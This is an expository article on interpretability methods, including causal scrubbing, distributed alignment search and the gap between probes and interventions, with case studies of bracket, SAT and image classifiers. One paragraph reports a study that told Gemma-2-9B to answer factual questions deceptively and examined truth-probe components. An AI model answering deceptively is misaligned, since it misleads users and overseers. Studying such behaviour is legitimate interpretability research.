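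Causal scrubbing tests a complete hypothesis about the network at once. For example, an investigator might claim that one part of the network carries A, another carries B, a later part combines them, and nothing else matters. If that is true, many activations should be interchangeable.

If the input is a cracked partition, the part of the network for A can receive its activations from any cracked wall, and the part for B from any partition. All other activations can come from a random wall. After the network combines the two features, the activations can come from any wall that is also safe, even a sound load-bearing one. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every replacement the hypothesis allows, with a new random choice each time. If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change.

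Chan and colleagues express the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the network's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_random is its loss when its outputs are shuffled among the inputs. If these losses are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, the hypothesis recovers 80%. This percentage can also be negative or exceed 100%.

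Wrong hypotheses about the walls would usually lower performance. If the part labelled A actually held the total and determined the verdict, choosing its replacement only by whether the wall is cracked would randomise B, and accuracy would fall to 75%. If some photographs had crosses and the network read only those, the cross would count as part of "everything else", so scrubbing would replace it with a random wall's cross or lack of one. Accuracy would then fall to 62.5%.

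But a hypothesis can pass because it is too weak to be informative. The hypothesis that the whole network computes the verdict allows replacements only between walls with the same verdict, so accuracy stays at 100% and the investigator learns nothing about A and B. A false hypothesis can also pass if the data don't separate the claimed feature from something else. If every cracked wall came from one camera, a part that detects the camera would pass as the part for A, because every replacement that matched on cracks would also match on camera. Chan and colleagues, who tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, recommend looking for ways a passing hypothesis could still be wrong.

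### Distributed alignment search

All these tests require the investigator to know which part of the activations to change. Single neurons are often the wrong choice, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* shows with a tiny network that computes A AND B. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", its two hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.94A − 0.34B

h₂ = 0.34A + 0.94B

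and the answer is "yes" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both features are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

If we copy h₁ from a cracked load-bearing wall (0.60) into a sound load-bearing wall, where h₂ is 0.94, the sum is only 1.54, and the verdict stays "safe" when it should become "unsafe". The copy fails because the two neurons are A and B rotated by 20 degrees. An investigator who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent cracks. If we rotate the values back, replace the first number with the cracked wall's and rotate again, the sum becomes 1.88 and the verdict changes to "unsafe".

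Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to look for such a rotation, without changing the network's weights. For many pairs of walls, it rotates the base and source activations, copies a few of the rotated numbers from the source to the base, undoes the rotation and compares the network's answer with the one the rule predicts. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch.

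The network trained on hierarchical equality gives one yes-or-no answer about two pairs of objects. In its first layer, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of up to 100% for the two component features. The best result with unrotated neurons was 73%. In the second layer, DAS reached at most 67%, as one would expect if the network had mostly combined the two features by then. These scores come from the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used to fit the rotation.

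Swapping activations can work along directions found by DAS even when it often fails along a probe's directions. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao studied a transformer that adds one to a binary number. Each output digit is the XOR of an input digit and a carry, and the carry is the AND of all the lower digits. Linear probes read all three quantities with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping activations along the probes' directions gave the predicted answer only 68–82% of the time. Swapping along directions found by DAS gave the predicted answer 96–98% of the time.

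DAS needs controls because it trains on the same outcome it reports. When Lu and colleagues replaced XOR in the hypothesis with AND or OR, interchange accuracy for the output step fell to 52–54%, where chance was 50%. On an untrained transformer, it was 50–51% for all three steps. But in the hierarchical equality study, DAS could increasingly control the answers of a random network as its hidden layer grew to many times the size of the input, because a larger random layer offers more directions to search.

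### Where probes and interventions disagree

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the two kinds of evidence in a vision transformer trained to count the black shapes in an image, from one to ten. The transformer has a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the image, plus a CLS token that is used to produce the answer. Huang and Chang made pairs of images that differed by one or more shapes, copied tokens between the images in each pair at each layer, and trained probes to read the count from the same kinds of token.

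In the middle layers, probes read the number of shapes poorly from tokens for patches that contained a shape. But copying one of these tokens from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the network's answer from one to two, even though the one-shape image already contained the same shape. In the final layers, probes read the count from these tokens over 90% of the time, but copying them had no effect. Probes read the count from the CLS token over 90% of the time by the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only near the end of the network.

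Huang and Chang suggest that attention takes information from the shape tokens in the middle layers and has stopped by the final layers. They checked 20 image pairs in one trained model. The finding that the final tokens are readable but unused is better supported. The low probe scores in the middle layers are harder to interpret, because each probe had only about 750 training images for 768 input values, and because a token can shift an answer from one to two without encoding the exact count.

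The opposite problem is a probe that succeeds everywhere. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe using all 4,096 numbers performed at its ceiling at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a language and image model. Interventions had their largest effect at layer 5, which could not be identified from the probe's results.

Tiwari and colleagues, whose truth probe appeared earlier, told the model Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of many components, few of them active at once. They ranked the 16,384 components by alignment with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False output was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 components.

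Removing the whole probe direction changed 18% of the answers, so the direction mattered. But its effect did not come mainly from the components most aligned with it. Components that ranked highly on both lists had a much larger effect than probe-only or random ones. Removing 16 of them changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. The probe-only components had more effect on the probe's reading. The model still answered True or False every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it.

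The 27% figure is the high end of the range. When the researchers chose the components using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared components changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only ones changed 8.5%. Nearly all the changes were from True to False (86 of 90 in one test), so removing the components pushed the model towards False without making it more honest.

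### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one reason why probes pick unused directions. They studied probes that predict a number by minimising squared error. Many researchers add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to keep the weights small. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions, the weight on each is

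weight = covariance with the feature / (variance + λ/n)

where *n* is the number of examples. Without a penalty, λ is zero, and a tiny variance in the denominator can turn a trivial covariance into a large weight.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the feature has a standard deviation of 1. A direction that the network uses has a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the feature, so its weight is 1/4. An unrelated direction has a standard deviation of 0.01. Chance typically gives it a covariance of about 0.00011 with the feature, and its variance is 0.0001, so its weight is about 1.1, more than four times the weight of the direction the network uses. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.2 for the used direction and about 0.00011 for the unrelated one.

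A probe can put a large weight on a direction along which the activations hardly vary. The weight barely affects the probe's predictions, but it turns the probe's overall direction away from the one the network uses. With thousands of such weights, the two directions can differ greatly. Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people born in the 1900s. They swapped activations between people along each direction and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the source person's.

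| Method | Squared error in reading birth year | Squared error in decade after the swap | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The probe trained without a penalty read the feature most accurately, but swapping along its direction worked no better than doing nothing. Emneby and colleagues trained probes with many different penalties and kept the one whose swaps worked best. Those swaps removed about half of the error. Too large a penalty made the swaps worse again.

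Testing on new data does not always expose the problem. In a small transformer whose correct answers the researchers could calculate exactly, the unpenalised probe read the feature about ten times better than the penalised one on held-out sequences, but had virtually no effect on the output. Their theory covers features measured on a continuous scale, and they leave probes for yes-or-no features to future work. For the walls, an investigator could still try several penalties, choose one by its effect on some pairs of walls, and report its effect on other pairs.

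### When an intervention misleads

Interventions can miss a feature that the network uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when a researcher ablates another component. Suppose the wall network records cracks in two places and treats a wall as cracked if either record shows one. Erasing the crack from one record of an unsafe wall changes nothing, but adding a crack to one record of a sound load-bearing wall changes the verdict. The investigator should therefore test both directions, and also ablate several places at once.

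An intervention can also succeed by changing the wrong feature. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found what seemed to be a perfect representation of whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second search within that representation split it almost perfectly into two representations of which words were present. The same check found no such split in the hierarchical equality network. In the wall example, a swap may transfer dampness rather than cracks if cracked walls are usually damp, so some source walls should be cracked and dry.

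A harder problem is that an intervention can create activations that never occur normally. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including DAS, did this. Some of these deviations are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can make an unused feature look used. Suppose one number, *c*, is +1 for cracked walls and −1 for sound ones, but no later layer uses it. Another number, *d*, is always 0, but raising it to 1 would make the network answer "unsafe". Neither explains the network's normal verdicts. Swapping activations from a cracked wall into a sound one along the diagonal between *c* and *d* changes the sound wall's values from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The verdict becomes "unsafe", which DAS would count as a success.

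Swapping both numbers in full gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the verdict, which reveals the mistake. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose this comparison with the full swap as a general check. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the remainder must change the output in the opposite direction.

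In six small language models, swapping a direction found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. For one word in a film review, swapping the whole activation at layer 10 had 9% of the effect of changing the whole input, while swapping only the DAS direction had 86%. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the full swap instead of rewarding it for ever larger effects. Interchange accuracy can hide the excess because it measures only whether the answer changed.

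Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often DAS succeeds through an abnormal pathway by planting such pathways in four language models. The planted pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt. When they pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" depended mainly on them. Measuring the distance from the altered activations to their nearest normal neighbours did not reveal the problem. On this task, the altered activations tended to be closer to normal ones when DAS succeeded through a planted pathway than when it succeeded genuinely.

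A better test was to keep later units within their normal range for the same answer and check whether the answer stayed the same. This identified the false successes well when individual units had left their range, but it was unreliable when only their combination was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only when the researchers had prevented DAS from using the genuine direction. The planted pathways therefore show what DAS can exploit, but probably overstate how often it does so in ordinary models.

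Finally, DAS as usually applied looks only for linear directions. It can therefore miss the layered, "onion"-like codes that Geiger and colleagues cite, in which small recurrent networks store sequences. Allowing any non-linear mapping doesn't solve this, because such a mapping can match any network to any algorithm, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under reasonable assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. An investigator who tries a more flexible search for A should therefore also run it on an untrained network and with a wrong label rule.

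## Which dissected networks turned out to compute the component tests?

Chan and colleagues tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer whose label, like the wall network's, is the AND of two simpler tests. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, described the transformer in 2022, having trained it to classify strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In a balanced string, every "(" pairs off with a later ")". The training data were 100,000 strings of up to 40 parentheses, each with its label but no information about the two tests.

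### Two tests for balanced parentheses

Both tests use a height that starts at zero at the right end of the string. Moving left, the height rises by one at each ")" and falls by one at each "(". The string passes the equal-count test if the height is zero at the left end. It passes the horizon test if the height never drops below zero. A balanced string passes both. The table shows this procedure for the string "())(()".

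| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Height, reading from the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of "(" from here to the end | 3/6 | 2/5 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0/1 |

The counts are equal, with three "(" and three ")". But the height is −1 at position 4 because no later ")" is left to close that "(", so the string is unbalanced.

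All four combinations of results are possible: "()" passes both tests, "((" fails both, "))" passes only the horizon test, and "())(()" passes only the equal-count test. But they are far from equally common. About 26% of the strings used to study Redwood's network were balanced. If the rest were random sequences of 40 parentheses, only about one in eight of them would have equal counts, so a network that ignored the horizon would still be about 91% accurate. Redwood's network was 99.99% accurate, so it could not have relied on counting alone. In contrast, the classifiers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained on data without any unbalanced strings that had equal counts, so the equal-count test alone could give every label.

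### How the information moves through the network

The network has three layers with two attention heads each. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from other positions in the string. The researchers numbered layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. Position 0 holds a start marker, and the network outputs its yes-or-no answer there.

According to the researchers' account, head 0.0 does the counting. At each position, it attends about equally to that position and to all later ones, so its output is roughly

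p u + (1 − p) v

where p is the share of "(" from that position to the end, as in the last row of the table, *u* is the contribution of a "(" and *v* is the contribution of a ")". The two contributions point in almost exactly opposite directions (their cosine is −0.995), so a single direction carries p. The share can replace the height. Counts are equal if p is exactly 1/2 at position 1, and a string stays above the horizon if p never exceeds 1/2.

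The fully connected parts of the first two layers then turn these shares into yes-or-no results: a horizon result at every position and a count result at position 1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the count result to the start marker. Head 2.1 detects a horizon failure at any position and writes its result to the start marker too, where the network combines the two results.

The count result includes a third check, whether the string starts with "(". This check is redundant because a string that starts with ")" always fails one of the other two tests.

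### Four expected clusters

The researchers tested this account by plotting strings according to the outputs of two heads, 2.0 and 2.1. For each string, they measured how far each head pushed the verdict towards "balanced" or "unbalanced" when the rest of the activations came from random strings. If each head carried the result of one test, the plot would have four clean clusters, one for each combination of results.

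The heads behaved as expected on two of the four groups of strings. Both pushed balanced strings towards "balanced". For strings that failed only the count test, head 2.0 pushed towards "unbalanced" and head 2.1 towards "balanced". But head 2.0 also pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that failed only the horizon test, although these strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and started with "(". Head 2.1 also pushed some strings that failed both tests towards "balanced".

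The researchers had some early evidence on the first anomaly. Another head, 1.1, seemed to detect some horizon failures and copy them to position 1, where head 2.0 gets its information.

The second anomaly has a fuller explanation. Head 0.0 doesn't attend only to later positions. It also gives some weight, b, to the earlier ones, so what it computes is closer to an adjusted share:

adjusted share = b × (share of "(" before this position) + (1 − b) × p

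Suppose b is 0.6 at the last position of the string ")))))(". The true share there is 1, a clear horizon failure, but the adjusted share is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which passes. Head 2.1 would not detect the failure, but the verdict would still be right because the string, with five ")" and one "(", fails the count test.

The researchers proved that this always works. When the counts are equal, half the symbols in the string are "(". If the share is above 1/2 from some position onwards, it must be below 1/2 before that position. Head 0.0 gives each later symbol more weight than each earlier one, so the adjusted share is also above 1/2. The true and adjusted horizon tests can therefore disagree only on strings that fail the count test. When a label is the AND of two tests and one test fails, the label doesn't determine what the other returns.

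### What causal scrubbing found

Causal scrubbing replaces activations with those from other strings that are equivalent under a hypothesis, then measures how much the network's performance drops. The researchers began with a simple hypothesis and refined it.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network left alone) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| None (outputs shuffled among strings) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
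| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry equal counts, head 2.1 carries the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, with "starts with (" added to the count test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, plus how head 0.0 supplies the count test | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As for 93%, plus a separate horizon test at each position, using the true share | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, using the adjusted share | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
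| Both detailed accounts together, with the adjusted share | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Adding "starts with (" to the hypothesis helped mainly on balanced strings, where the loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65. Under the simpler hypothesis, scrubbing a balanced string could replace head 2.0's output with its output on any string with equal counts of "(" and ")", including one that started with ")". Head 2.0's output on such a string pushes the network towards "unbalanced", so the network got the balanced string wrong.

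The simpler hypothesis had still scored 88%, and the researchers observed that someone with only that figure would not have known the hypothesis needed changing. "Equal counts" and "equal counts and starts with (" agree on most strings, so swapping activations according to the wrong one usually does no harm. Scrubbing therefore hardly penalises a hypothesis that is close to correct, and the researchers expected that their improved hypotheses were also slightly wrong about where the network's boundaries lie.

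It can also penalise a nearly correct hypothesis heavily. When the hypothesis treats each position separately, scrubbing draws up to 40 independent replacements for one string. A false alarm in any of them can make head 2.1 signal a failure, which is why the score fell to 77%. The score rose to 81% when the researchers drew the activations at each position from two strings instead of one. They did not count this as better evidence, because mixing the sources had only diluted the false alarms and the hypothesis also allowed the harsher replacements that scored 77%.

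### Worse than a constant guess

One of the researchers later pointed out a problem with the most detailed account. A program that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573

The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, more than twice that of the constant guess. The two accounts that treat each position separately also had a higher loss than the constant guess, and the original 88% hypothesis had a loss only slightly lower. "Loss recovered" doesn't show this because it measures how far the loss is from that of shuffled outputs, which do far worse than a constant guess when a network is very confident.

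The researcher still considered the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence and so incurs a large loss on each mistake. The figures fit this. If nearly all the loss comes from the 18% of answers that are wrong, the average loss on each is about 6.8, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.1%. The researcher expected refitting the output scale to bring the loss well below that of a constant guess, but did not report trying it. A commenter replied that such numbers need very extensive justification before anyone else should care about them.

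Accuracy gives the explanation some support. The scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". That improvement is less than a third of the original network's improvement over the same baseline. So there is good evidence that separate heads carry something close to the two component tests, but much weaker evidence for the details of how earlier layers compute them.

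*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows that a completely wrong hypothesis can score 100%. In one example, the correct label is the XOR of two bits, but the model outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. The hypothesis is that the model outputs the second bit. Scrubbing by that hypothesis corrects some answers and spoils as many, so the average loss stays the same. The parenthesis classifier is less exposed to this problem because it makes almost no mistakes that scrubbing could correct by accident. The post recommends checking the loss on individual inputs instead of the average.

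### A transformer that tries every assignment

Logic puzzles provide a second case. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a transformer to judge formulas such as

(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) and …

with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Deciding this for clauses with two terms each is called the 2-SAT problem. The network gives its answer as one final symbol, "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable.

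Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments. We can define a component feature for each one, "this assignment satisfies the formula", and the label is the OR of all 32. A network doesn't have to compute the label that way, since there are efficient methods for 2-SAT that don't try every assignment.

The researchers generated a million formulas of each kind and trained a two-layer network on 60% of them. The network was right on 99.76% of the test formulas. They found that its two layers do different jobs.

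The first layer splits the formula into clauses. At the second term of each clause, it attends mainly to that clause's two terms. To test this, Palumbo and colleagues worked out a typical activation for every possible clause and matched the network's activations to the nearest one. This recovered every clause in their test formulas, apart from the order of the two terms, which doesn't affect the answer.

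The second layer evaluates the clauses. Only 34 of its 512 hidden units noticeably affect the network's answer. All 34 push it towards "satisfiable", and a strong response from any one is enough to produce that answer, so the output step works much like an OR. Whether a unit responds depends on which assignments satisfy the formula.

Some units, however, respond to several assignments, and different units can respond to the same one. A few units respond less when a particular assignment works. Palumbo and colleagues therefore compared two descriptions of the units. The simpler one gives each unit a list of assignments and predicts a response if any of them works. The other uses decision trees, which can also express exceptions.

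| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas for which the description gets at least one of the 34 units wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Formulas whose verdict changes when the description replaces the units | 0.3% | 1.3% |

These are upper limits from a 95% confidence calculation. The simple lists predict what the units do less accurately but reproduce the verdict better, so an investigator who checked only the output would prefer the less accurate description of the units. Palumbo and colleagues similarly criticize causal scrubbing and interchange interventions, which tend to compare outputs without directly checking the states in between. This is also why "equal counts" could score 88% as a description of head 2.0.

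Palumbo and colleagues counted a unit as responding when its activation was above 0.5, but the replacement test worked this well only when they set every responding unit to 2. Without this boost, verdicts changed for 13.5% of formulas with the simple lists and 24.9% with the trees. The descriptions therefore capture which units respond but not how strongly they respond, which also affects the verdict.

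Still, this is good evidence that the network evaluates assignments. It mostly does so in overlapping groups, so a search for a single unit that represents a given assignment could easily fail. Evaluating assignments is also practical only for small formulas. With 40 variables there are more than a trillion assignments, so a network would have to find another way to get the label right.

### Finding a solution from one bit

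In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) had already trained a network, NeuroSAT, on formulas with up to 40 variables and clauses of varying length. NeuroSAT keeps a list of numbers for each clause, each variable and each variable's negation. It updates these lists in repeated rounds by passing information between clauses and variables. The only training label was whether the formula was satisfiable.

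To remove shortcuts, the researchers built the training data from pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that differed only in whether one term in one clause was negated. Crude statistics, such as the number of clauses, were therefore useless for telling the two apart.

NeuroSAT classified 85% of test formulas correctly. On a satisfiable formula, it typically predicted "unsatisfiable" with low confidence for several rounds, then switched abruptly to "satisfiable" with high confidence. At the switch, the lists for the variables and their negations split into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues treated one cluster as true and the other as false, tried both ways of doing this, and obtained a working assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. The network had classified 73% of them as satisfiable, so its activations nearly always contained a solution when it answered "satisfiable".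 *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) also recovered near-optimal assignments from networks trained only to predict satisfiability.

Random guessing is a sufficient baseline for these results, because someone who knew only that a formula with 40 variables and about 200 clauses was satisfiable would almost never guess an assignment that worked. The clustering method doesn't train on correct assignments, so it can't have learned to solve the formulas itself.

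The evidence that NeuroSAT uses the assignment to reach its verdict is less direct. It is mainly that the clusters form when the answer changes. Selsam and colleagues did not alter the clusters to check whether the verdict changed too. In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for the quantities that guide the search and found one called support, which people had already used to design methods for these problems. A variable supports a clause if it is the only one that makes the clause true. If x, y and z are all true, for example, x supports the clause "x or not y or not z". A variable with a lot of support is probably set correctly, because changing it would make many clauses false.

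Two directions accounted for over 95% of the variation in NeuroSAT's activations, and Shoham and colleagues found the concept of support and related concepts in them. They then trained a simpler network to reproduce these concepts. It had 91% fewer weights than NeuroSAT and solved formulas equally well. This shows that the concepts are sufficient for solving the formulas, but not that NeuroSAT itself depends on them.

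Selsam and colleagues also trained the same design on a different set of formulas, in which every unsatisfiable one contained a small contradiction. This network learned to detect the contradictions instead of searching for a solution, and its activations showed which variables were involved. The label still meant "satisfiable or not", so the difference in what the networks learned came from the training data.

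### Bracket networks with a different training target

A more recent study of brackets seems to contradict the parenthesis result. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings with 20 or more kinds of bracket. These networks learned to predict the next symbol rather than a yes-or-no label, so every position in a string gave them a training signal.

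The researchers looked for three features: depth (how many brackets are open), distance (how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure) and the top of the stack (the most recently opened bracket that is not yet closed). Probes for depth and distance correlated with the true values at 0.67 and 0.35, respectively. A probe identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy, and at each closing bracket the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket.

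Interventions separated the features more clearly. On harder versions of the task, blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random attention link. Removing the depth direction from the activations had no effect on accuracy. Neither did removing the two main distance directions, although removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 points on average. Sharma and colleagues conclude that all three features can be decoded but the network causally uses only the top of the stack.

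That conclusion is too strong, and some of the reasons are in the paper's appendix. The interventions were of different kinds. When Sharma and colleagues removed the top-of-stack direction from the activations, as they had done for depth and distance, the effect was much smaller than when they blocked attention. When they removed the probes' directions from the numbers that determine where the second layer attends, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The network therefore seems to use these directions to find the bracket, even if it no longer needs them afterwards.

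The accuracy measure also rewards tracking the top of the stack rather than the depth. It counts how often the network predicts the right kind of closing bracket, which depends only on the most recent bracket still open, so a network could score perfectly without computing depth. Redwood's classifier handles only one kind of bracket, so the top of the stack doesn't help determine which closing symbol fits, but the correct label depends on a quantity equivalent to depth at every position.

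Sharma and colleagues also tried a task with two answers, choosing a singular or plural verb to match the subject of a sentence. A probe read the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy, and blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained networks. In the fourth, the first layer did part of the computation, so the researchers had to block attention in both layers to reduce accuracy to chance. Because the label in this task is the feature itself, the experiment doesn't show whether a network would separate the parts of a more complex rule.

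Removing depth severely harms performance when the target requires it. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained networks on strings that interleave several kinds of bracket, each of which must balance separately. At each position, the network lists every symbol that could come next, and a closing bracket is allowed only if the depth for its kind is above zero. Removing a depth direction reduced the share of strings with no errors to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Singh removed the direction only from the final activations, just before the output step, so the result shows that the output step reads depth but doesn't show how the earlier computation uses it.

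A network may also represent the steps of a standard method without following it. The transformer in *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) learned to find a chosen digit of a number written in a given base. The usual formula divides the number by a power of the base, and the network's activations contained quantities resembling the quotients. But interventions showed that the digit position affected the answer through earlier information that bypassed those quotients. The network kept the number, the base and the digit position mostly separate until late in the computation, then combined them.

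## Can the label rule be recovered from a network when the investigator does not know it?

Redwood's researchers knew which tests determine whether a string is balanced before they examined their network, so they could look for parts that corresponded to those tests. An engineer who inherits a network without documentation has no such list, and can't train a probe to detect cracks, for example, before suspecting that cracks matter.

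Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, describes two public contests in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023). Casper invented two secret yes-or-no rules, trained a small network on each, and published the networks with a few hints. Contestants had to recover each rule as a short program and explain how the network worked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn fully solved the challenge about images. In the challenge about pairs of numbers, they explained much of the network but didn't find the rule, and they argued that finding it from the network would be intractable.

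### Distance from a hidden image

The image network was a small convolutional network for the standard pictures of handwritten digits. Casper chose one picture, a handwritten 1, and measured every picture's distance from it by adding up the differences in brightness over all pixels:

D(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − cᵢ|

Here *x* is the input and *c* is the chosen picture. Pictures with a small or large distance got the label 1, and those in between got 0. The component features are therefore "near" and "far", and the label rule is near OR far. The network labelled 95.58% of test pictures correctly.

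Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first plotted the activations of the last hidden layer, which has 200 units, along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed a V, with pictures labelled 0 at the corner and pictures labelled 1 along the two arms. They then generated inputs that strongly activated each unit. These inputs looked like the digit 1 for the units responsible for one arm, and like its photographic negative for those responsible for the other. They counted 48 detectors for the digit, 31 anti-detectors for its negative, and 121 units that did nothing. Both kinds of detector pushed the network towards label 1, so it answered 0 only when neither group responded strongly.

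This matches the secret rule closely. If every pixel of *c* is black (0) or white (1), then a pixel's difference from *c* and its difference from the negative of *c* always add up to 1. Being far from the picture is the same as being near its negative. The distance also becomes a weighted sum of the pixels:

D(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ − 2 Σᵢ xᵢ (cᵢ − ½)

By trial and error, the solvers found that the last sum in this formula, with a lower and an upper threshold, separated the two labels. They did not write it as a distance, but apart from its sign and scale, and small differences due to grey pixels, the sum is Casper's distance. They had therefore recovered the variable behind the label, and Casper confirmed the answer. Their version of the rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures.

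They also tested whether the network used the detectors. On pictures that resembled the 1, holding the detectors at their lowest value reduced performance to 50%, while doing the same to the anti-detectors had almost no effect. On pictures that resembled the negative, the results were reversed. Setting the units to zero instead would have been misleading, because the anti-detectors' resting value is below zero and zeroing them pushed the network's answer towards 1 on almost every picture. When they tested the whole explanation with causal scrubbing, 93–94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

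Two things made this challenge easier. Casper had published the chosen picture as a hint and later regretted it, because one person found the rule just by experimenting with the network's outputs. The rule also depends on a single weighted sum of pixels, which a network can easily compute. Ordinary digit classifiers seem harder to read. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series published by the AI company Anthropic, found that the neurons of such networks appeared inscrutable once there was a hidden layer.

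### Three inequalities and a remainder

The number network was a one-layer transformer. It took in two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it was right on 97.27% of the other half. The secret program starts with a score of zero and changes it in four steps:

- If x² < 200√y (call this P), add 3.
- If y² < 600√x (call this Q), subtract 2.
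- Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, divide by 8, and call the remainder *m*. Add m − 5.
- If x + y < 133 (call this R) and the score is now below −3, add 5.5.

The answer is 1 if the final score is zero or more. Working through the cases gives this table, in which "R" means the answer is 1 if R is true and 0 if R is false.

| Remainder m | Only Q true | P and Q true | Only P true | Neither true |
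|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | R | 0 | R |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | R |
| 2 or 3 | R | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 or 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answers can be pictured as a grid with one row for each *x*. The remainder, which is the periodic part of the rule, is constant along a row because it depends only on *x*. Within a row, the answer can change only where P, Q or R changes. In row 16, where *m* is 0, the answer is 0 up to y = 1, then 1 up to y = 48, then 0 again. In row 17, where *m* is 6, the answer is 0 up to y = 2 and 1 after that. Neighbouring rows can therefore look very different, which gives the grid irregular horizontal bars crossed by curved boundaries.

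### Two learned filters

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network was right on 98.6% of all pairs, including those it had trained on. The network produces its answer at a third position, after the two numbers, so attention has to bring information about *x* and *y* to that position. They fixed each head's attention weights at their averages, so that every pair used the same weights. The network was still right on 92.7% of pairs, and they concluded that attention did little of interest.

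With attention fixed, each number makes its own separate contribution to the activations at the third position. The solvers found two directions that mattered most. The value along each direction is

f(x) + g(y)

where *f* and *g* are tables of learned values, one for each number. They called each of these sums a filter. The network answers 1 when both filters are above their thresholds, and the layer after attention computes this AND. The two filters reproduced 97.9% of the answers of the network with fixed attention, and 91.5% of the original network's answers.

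The number network combines two yes-or-no features with an AND, but the solvers found none of Casper's inequalities in those features. They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in the grid in compressed form and filled in the gaps. If they are right, the network never learned the rule, so the rule could not be recovered from its weights.

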